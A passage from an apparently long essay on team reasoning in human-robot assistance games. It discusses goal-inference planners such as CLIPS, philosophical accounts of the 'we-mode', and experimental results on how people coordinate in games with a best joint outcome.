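By using a joint plan, CLIPS also avoids the reasoning about beliefs about beliefs that makes decentralized POMDPs so hard to solve. A year earlier, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had avoided such reasoning in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* by treating a human and a robot as a single group agent with one goal and one plan.

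Their program observed such a pair from outside and inferred which gem the pair was after. Ying and colleagues compared its inferences with those of 120 people, who each watched 10 of the 20 scenes. Half of them saw the human's instruction to the robot. The correlation between the program's inferences and people's was 0.97 with the instruction and 0.93 without it. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that if the human and the robot share one mind, as in the model, the human has no reason to tell the robot the plan. They justify the model as an approximation that is much simpler than representing each player's beliefs about the other.

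This program computes the best plan for a group, but it doesn't belong to the group and has no part to perform. Team reasoning therefore requires both computing the group's plan and acting because of the result.

CLIPS does act, but it attributes the joint plan to the human. A robot that treated its own actions as evidence about that plan could make serious mistakes. For example, if it hadn't moved so far, it might infer that the human had a goal she didn't need its help to reach. CLIPS therefore updates its beliefs only on the human's actions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the robot's own actions come from a different policy than the joint one it attributes to her.

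If the robot is certain of the goal, the difference hardly matters, because the action that leaves the fewest steps is its part in the best joint plan. If it is uncertain, it may choose an action that isn't part of the best joint plan for any goal. Suppose she is equally likely to want either of two gems. Fetching the left key leaves 5 steps if she wants the first gem and 21 if she wants the second. For the right key, the numbers are reversed. Unlocking a door that is useful for both gems leaves 8 steps either way. CLIPS would unlock the door, since 8 is less than the average of 13 for either key, although the best plan for each gem starts with fetching a key. This is sensible, but the robot has chosen its own best action given its beliefs about her plan.

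### Where the "we" is

Hakli doesn't think a group needs a mind of its own. In his description of the we-mode, individuals form a group agent by changing their point of view from "I" to "we", and they remain separate agents who decide what to do. But Tuomela's theory, on which he relies, seems to require more of the members. *Planning in the We-mode* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2017) explains that, for Tuomela, a group's beliefs and intentions derive from those of its members, whose mental states are about things in their own right and come with felt experience. If a robot has no such states, only the human in a group of one human and one robot could supply them.

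Tuomela argues that nobody can be collectively committed alone, so a robot that simulates the group while the human thinks only of her own task would not be acting in the we-mode. Hakli's first option, in which the robot and the human really decide together, has a better chance of meeting Tuomela's conditions.

In *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, Petersson (2016) doubts that Tuomela's conditions capture team reasoning. In one of Tuomela's analyses, a person has a we-mode intention if she intends to do her part in a joint action, partly because she believes that the others will do theirs and that they all believe this. Two people who expect each other to choose Low in Hi-Lo can meet these conditions, because each intends to do her part in (Low, Low) and has correct beliefs about the other. But neither has asked what "we" should do, so the agency transformation is missing.

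In his reply to Ludwig, Tuomela says that he was elucidating the we-mode, not defining it, and that the we-mode rests on a "we-perspective". Petersson tries to explain what such a perspective is. Someone on the phone to her family might say "it's raining" and mean that it is raining at home. She doesn't mention the place, but it determines whether what she says is true. Similarly, an intention to turn a page succeeds only if the person who has it turns the page, even if she doesn't think about herself. Petersson suggests that an individual can also have an intention whose subject is her group, and which succeeds only if the group acts.

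Petersson's account is easier to apply to a robot, because it describes the "we" by what would count as success. If a passer-by places the first brick, a robot that only wants the tower built has what it wanted, but a robot that intends that "we" place the brick has not carried out its intention, though it may be happy to drop that intention. The account doesn't require the human to share the robot's perspective, so even a robot that simulates the group could have a we-perspective. Petersson adds that successful collective action needs further conditions, such as communication.

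### Whether individuals could do the same

Kirk Ludwig, another philosopher of collective action, argues that we can understand the we-mode with the concepts we already apply to individuals. In an argument that Tuomela quotes, Ludwig considers two pieces of reasoning about Hi-Lo. In the first, "we" intend to maximise the group's payoff, and (High, High) is the only way to do so, so I will choose High. In the second, "you and I" each intend to maximise the group's payoff. I should then choose High if you choose High and Low if you choose Low, so I reach no conclusion.

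Ludwig objects that the second argument, unlike the first, leaves out the fact that there is only one way to maximise the group's payoff, whether the players think as "we" or as "you and I". If both players know this, and know that they both intend to maximise that payoff, each knows what to do. If several outcomes tie for best, thinking as "we" won't help them choose either.

Tuomela replies that in the we-mode the group is the primary chooser. It compares all four outcomes and selects (High, High), and that choice binds its members. Two individuals who each want the best for the group are still somewhat uncertain about each other. He also relies on a theorem of Bacharach's. When both players are certain to act for the team, (High, High) is the only equilibrium of the game between teams, but (Low, Low) is also an equilibrium if the same people reason as benefactors. Tuomela concedes that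 individual reasoning can sometimes do as well with extra assumptions, such as agreements that people keep.

The theorem shows that the two kinds of reasoning can lead to different results. But it begins with a game in which teams choose, so it can't show that individuals need a special concept of "we" to reason as members of a team. Ludwig's argument also has a gap. His players know which pair of actions is best, but to conclude "I choose High", each has to infer her own action from that pair without separately predicting what the other will do. Team reasoning adds this step. Ludwig may be right that individuals can take it without an irreducible "we", but best-reply reasoning doesn't provide it.

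Others have also questioned the distinction. Duijf (2017), in *Beyond team-directed reasoning*, shows that team reasoning recommends the same actions as a certain type of I-mode intention. Miller (2023), in *Joint actions*, asks whether anyone can ultimately separate the we-mode from the pro-group I-mode. A programmer can leave this dispute open, because the robot has to compare the pairs of actions, find the best one and perform its own part whether Ludwig or Tuomela is right.

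### Planning while acting and following a stored policy

A designer could do this planning in advance and give the robot only its own policy from the pair. A complete policy covers every history that can occur in the game, including those in which the human makes a mistake, so the robot would behave like one that planned during the task. Such a policy would take too long to compute for large games, so CLIPS plans during the task and estimates costs only for situations close to the current one.

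But planning during the task doesn't make a robot a team reasoner. During training, AssistanceZero searched before each move, using predictions of the human's actions. Storing a plan doesn't rule out team reasoning either. People often make a plan one day and carry it out the next, and Michael Bratman, whose theory of planning Hakli draws on, holds that intentions are useful partly because we don't keep reconsidering them.

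Hakli and Mäkelä describe a related dispute about plans made by one person. John Pollock argues that a person can't evaluate an action by itself when it could be the first step of several plans, and has to compare the plans instead. Paul Weirich replies that a good plan never requires a step that is worse than the alternatives, if we count the step's later benefits. Hakli and Mäkelä think both can be right, because Weirich is mainly concerned with what makes an action rational and Pollock with how someone with limited time should decide. Similarly, each half of an optimal joint policy is a best reply to the other half, but knowing this isn't enough for two players to find the pair.

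Hakli's use of commitment also helps when a robot replans. In the two-button game, a robot that switched codes when goal 2 became more common lost nearly all the reward if the human kept to the old code. Under Hakli's rule, a member who finds a better plan that affects the others has to tell them and wait until the group has considered it, so the robot would keep to the old code until it and the human could switch together. A robot that stored only its own half of the old plan would also keep to the old code, but it couldn't find or propose the better one.

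Suppose one robot works out the best joint plan overnight and saves its own part to a file, while a second robot comes from the factory with the same file. The two then behave in the same way, but the first is following a conclusion it reached from what was best for the pair, while the second is following its designer's conclusion. If the first robot then lost its planning program, the two would differ only in their history.

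## What people do in games with a best joint outcome

An engineer can read a robot's program to find out whether it compared pairs of policies. But a person carries out the human half of an optimal joint policy, and experimenters usually see only her choices, not how she reached them. Psychologists and economists have therefore looked for games in which team reasoning and its rivals lead to different choices.

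### Passing up a pound

Hi-Lo is a poor test of team reasoning, because choosing High is also part of an equilibrium. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, used five games in which the best outcome for the pair is not an equilibrium. This is the first of them, with payoffs in pounds and the row player's payoff listed first:

| | Other chooses C | Other chooses D | Other chooses E |
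|---|---|---|---|
| You choose C | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 5, 5 |
| You choose D | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 5, 9 |
| You choose E | 5, 5 | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

The pair earns the most, £16, if both choose C. But the best reply to C is D, the best reply to D is E, and the best reply to E is E, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose E. Each player should therefore choose C according to team reasoning and E according to standard game theory.

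Eighty-one people, mostly students, played each game once with an anonymous partner and were paid their winnings from one game drawn at random. In the first game, 53 per cent chose C, 32 per cent D and 15 per cent E. In the other four, between 54 and 86 per cent chose C. At least three quarters of those who chose C did so expecting their partner to choose it too, even though the best reply to C would have earned them £1 more. Colman and colleagues conclude that these players were trying to maximise the pair's payoff.

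That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show team reasoning. Someone who reasons as an individual and wants the highest total will also choose C if she expects her partner to. The result counts against selfish best replies, but a payoff transformation could explain it without any change from "I" to "we".

The same people had first made choices in four short stories. Each option gave some money to the chooser and some to her partner, and each person received what she gave herself plus what her partner gave her. In a story about raising money for charity, for example, one option gave £5 to the chooser and £6 to the partner, and another gave £6 and £4. The next table compares the option with the highest total to the one best for the chooser.

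| Story | Cost to the chooser of the highest total | Gain to the partner | Chose the highest total | Chose what was best for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising money for charity | £1 | £2 | 59% | 35% |
| Campaigning against a crop trial | £2 | £3 | 49% | 36% |
| Prize draw | £1 | £4 | 23% | 54% |
| Online poker | £1 | £3 | 22% | 59% |

The players kept the money in every case, and the experimenters told them the stories were only there to explain the payoffs. Even so, players chose the highest total about twice as often when the story described a common cause. The payoffs can't easily explain this, since the sacrifice did the partner more good in the prize draw than in either of the first two stories. The difference fits Bacharach's view that a person's frame affects whether she sees a problem as "ours". But the stories may also have made people more generous, and generosity alone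 is enough to lead someone to choose the highest total, because that option adds most to the pair's earnings whatever the partner does.

### One step ahead of a random partner

Cognitive hierarchy theory explains coordination without team reasoning. It assumes that each player thinks a limited number of steps ahead and believes the others think fewer. In the most common version, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives a best reply to level-0 players, and a level-2 player gives a best reply to players at lower levels.

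In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player expects her partner to choose High half the time, so she chooses High, and so do players at every higher level. Gold and Colman rejected this even-chance argument as self-contradictory for rational players. Cognitive hierarchy theory avoids the contradiction because it describes players who are wrong about each other.

It can also account for some of the choices in the 2008 games. In a comment in the same volume of the journal, Sugden suggested a population of 50 per cent team reasoners, 40 per cent level-1 players and 10 per cent level-0 players. Jurgis Karpus and Gold mention this mixture when discussing a later experiment, but it is easy to check against the 2008 payoffs. All the team reasoners choose C, as do a third of the level-0 players, and the level-1 players choose the option with the highest average payoff against a partner who chooses at random.

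| Game | Level-1 choice | C predicted by the mixture | C observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | E | 53% | 57% |
| 3 | C or D (tied) | 53–93% | 56% |
| 4 | C | 93% | 86% |
| 5 | E | 53% | 54% |

Sugden's mixture fits the results well, although he proposed it after they were known. It explains why C was so much more popular in Game 4, the only game where C is the single best reply to a partner who chooses at random. Colman and colleagues attribute C's popularity there to the £4 it added to the pair's total compared with the equilibrium, but the difference was also £4 in Game 1, where only 53 per cent chose C. So choosing C in Game 4 is weak evidence of team reasoning. Game 5 is more informative, because E earns the chooser more than C whatever her partner does.

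### Three tens and a nine

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tests team reasoning against cognitive hierarchy theory in games where both players receive a prize only if they choose the same option. One game offered three prizes of 10 and one of 9, distinguishable only by their amounts.

A level-1 player expects her partner to choose each option a quarter of the time. Each 10 is then worth 2.5 on average and the 9 is worth 2.25, so she picks a 10. A team reasoner notices that if the players cannot tell the 10s apart, two people who each pick a 10 will match only one time in three and get about 3.3 on average. If both choose the 9, they are certain to get 9, so this is the best plan for the pair.

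The button game with two equally good codes has the same structure, because the safe option is worth more than picking a code at random and hoping to match. Someone who chooses the 9 has understood why a pair might do better by ignoring the codes.

Bardsley and colleagues ran an experiment in Amsterdam that strongly supported team reasoning and another in Nottingham that supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Participants also did word tasks, which encouraged them to look for the odd one out in Amsterdam and gave them more scope to pick a favourite in Nottingham. Bardsley and colleagues speculate that these habits carried over to the number games. If so, a fairly small change in what people had just been doing changed how they tried to coordinate.

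Even a choice of 9 doesn't show which way a player reasoned. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, point out that a level-1 player might also see only two options, "a 10" and "the 9". If she expects her partner to be equally likely to choose either, the 9 is worth 4.5 and any particular 10 is worth about 1.7, so she chooses the 9. Experimenters can't observe how people describe the options to themselves. Bardsley and Ule note that two earlier studies asked people to coordinate on a segment of a disc and found much the same behaviour, which one research team took as evidence for a cognitive hierarchy and the other as evidence for team reasoning.

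In another version of cognitive hierarchy theory, level-0 players choose whatever first attracts them. This explains many results but not all. In a 1994 experiment, people who had to name the same number as a partner most often said 1, which was not the most common answer when people could name any number they liked. The 2010 experiments confirmed that people coordinate on options they neither favour themselves nor expect others to favour.

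Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2013) tested eleven games in which two people each chose one of three slices of a pie. They assumed that team reasoners would choose the slice that stood out for having payoffs unlike those of the other two. According to Karpus and Gold, this was the most popular choice in seven of the games. But when two slices paid both players 10 and the third paid both 9, only 18 per cent chose the third, compared with 96 per cent when it paid both players 11.

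The first of those results could mean that most people didn't team reason, or that they did but overlooked the risk of picking different 10s. Another explanation, from Karpus and Gold, is that team reasoners first narrow the options to those that would benefit both players most and only then look for a way to coordinate. Results like this are ambiguous because every test of team reasoning also tests the experimenter's assumption about what the team is trying to achieve. In an assistance game, J determines which pair of policies is best if both players follow it, but not whether people will allow for the chance that they follow different ones.

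### Winning and losing together

Bardsley and Ule looked for a game that separates the two theories without giving the players different payoffs. Two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. If they name the same number, both win that amount. Otherwise, both lose the larger number.

The pair does best if both name 10. But against a partner who chooses at random, naming 10 loses 8 on average, while the best replies, 2 and 3, lose only 5.2. Level-1 players, who assume such a partner, should therefore choose 2 or 3, and Bardsley and Ule prove that higher-level players should too.

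Forty-four people in Amsterdam played the game in two ways. When both players chose freely, 64 per cent chose 10 and 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. When players knew that a computer was picking their partner's number at random, about 14 per cent chose 10. So most of the people who chose 10 when both players chose freely can't have been treating their partner's choice as random. Generosity can't explain the choice either, since the two players earned the same amount as each other in every outcome.

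The results are less clear about what people do when they face a random partner. Only 11 per cent chose 2 or 3, and the most common choice was 1, which is never a good reply. These choices don't fit cognitive hierarchy theory, but some people may have been trying to reply to a random partner and doing it badly.

In a second experiment with 90 people, players had to solve a puzzle to find the best number. In the hardest version, a match on x paid most if 9ˣ = 59,049, which makes the best number 5. The best numbers in the other two versions were 7 and 8, so people couldn't succeed by choosing 10 because it stood out. In each version, between 46 and 50 per cent of people chose the best number. Bardsley and Ule also had a computer choose for one player and told the other player that it would choose the best number. Of the people who found the number in that condition, 83 per cent had also chosen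 it with a human partner, so most people who could solve the puzzle were willing to rely on a stranger to solve it too. Some people were more cautious with a human, since 26 of the 35 who changed their answer had chosen a lower number with the human partner.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people coordinate by replying to random choices, but they don't exclude every kind of individual reasoning. Someone who correctly expected 64 per cent of people to choose 10 should choose it herself, because it wins 2.8 on average and every other number loses money. A strong Stackelberg reasoner would also choose 10, because a partner who anticipated that choice would make it too. In the 2008 games, a Stackelberg reasoner would never choose C, since her partner's best reply would leave her with less than she could get from E. Those games therefore separate team reasoning from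 Stackelberg reasoning, although generosity could also explain their results. The number game rules out generosity but leaves Stackelberg reasoning as a possible explanation.

Colman and colleagues compared all three theories in 2014 using twelve games. Each player had three options in eight of the games and four options in the rest. The results were mixed. Karpus and Gold suspect that the games were so complicated that many participants chose at random or responded as if they expected the other player to do so.

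### From numbers to buttons

Bardsley and Ule suggest that sharing a fate may be enough to make strangers identify as a group. If they are right, the identical payoffs of an assistance game should help people identify with the robot. But their participants shared real money with another person, even when a computer chose the number. A robot's reward is a number in its program, and users may not feel that they and the robot win and lose together. The AssistanceZero study gave people an artificial partner, but it measured how much the partner helped, not whether people identified with it as a group.

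The experiments also leave out the private goal. In the number game, both players know everything that matters, and each has to find only one action. In the button game, a person with goal 2 has to give up the reward for pressing x so that the other player can infer her goal from her press, and she has to do this as part of a rule that also covers goal 1. Bardsley and Ule deliberately avoided repeated games because signalling and learning, which assistance games often depend on, would have made the results harder to interpret.

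For the same reason, a designer shouldn't take Bacharach's ω from these percentages. In the button game, the best protocol changed at ω = 5/9, or about 0.56. Sugden's mixture for the 2008 games would make ω 0.5, which favours the protocol in which the robot takes the safe option after x. The number game would make ω 0.64 if everyone who chose 10 was team reasoning, and that favours the coordinator's code.

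The button game could serve as an experiment. A level-1 person expects the robot to respond at random, so she presses x whatever her goal is, as the expert does. A level-1 robot expects her to press at random, so it takes the safe option. Players at higher levels have no reason to act differently, so the pair still scores 8.5, whereas two team reasoners would use the code and score 10.6. The paperclip and staple game would be less useful because replies starting from the expert's policy lead to the same pair of policies that team reasoning selects.

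A person who pressed y for goal 2 might still be a Stackelberg reasoner who expected the robot to work out her code. Karpus and Gold suggest asking participants to explain their choices, or encouraging them to think as a group or as individuals before they play. The second method would work especially well with a robot. If people used the code more often after thinking about "us", greater concern for the robot's payoff couldn't be the reason, because its payoff is the same as theirs. And if they knew that the robot behaved identically in both conditions, they would have no reason to expect anything different from it.
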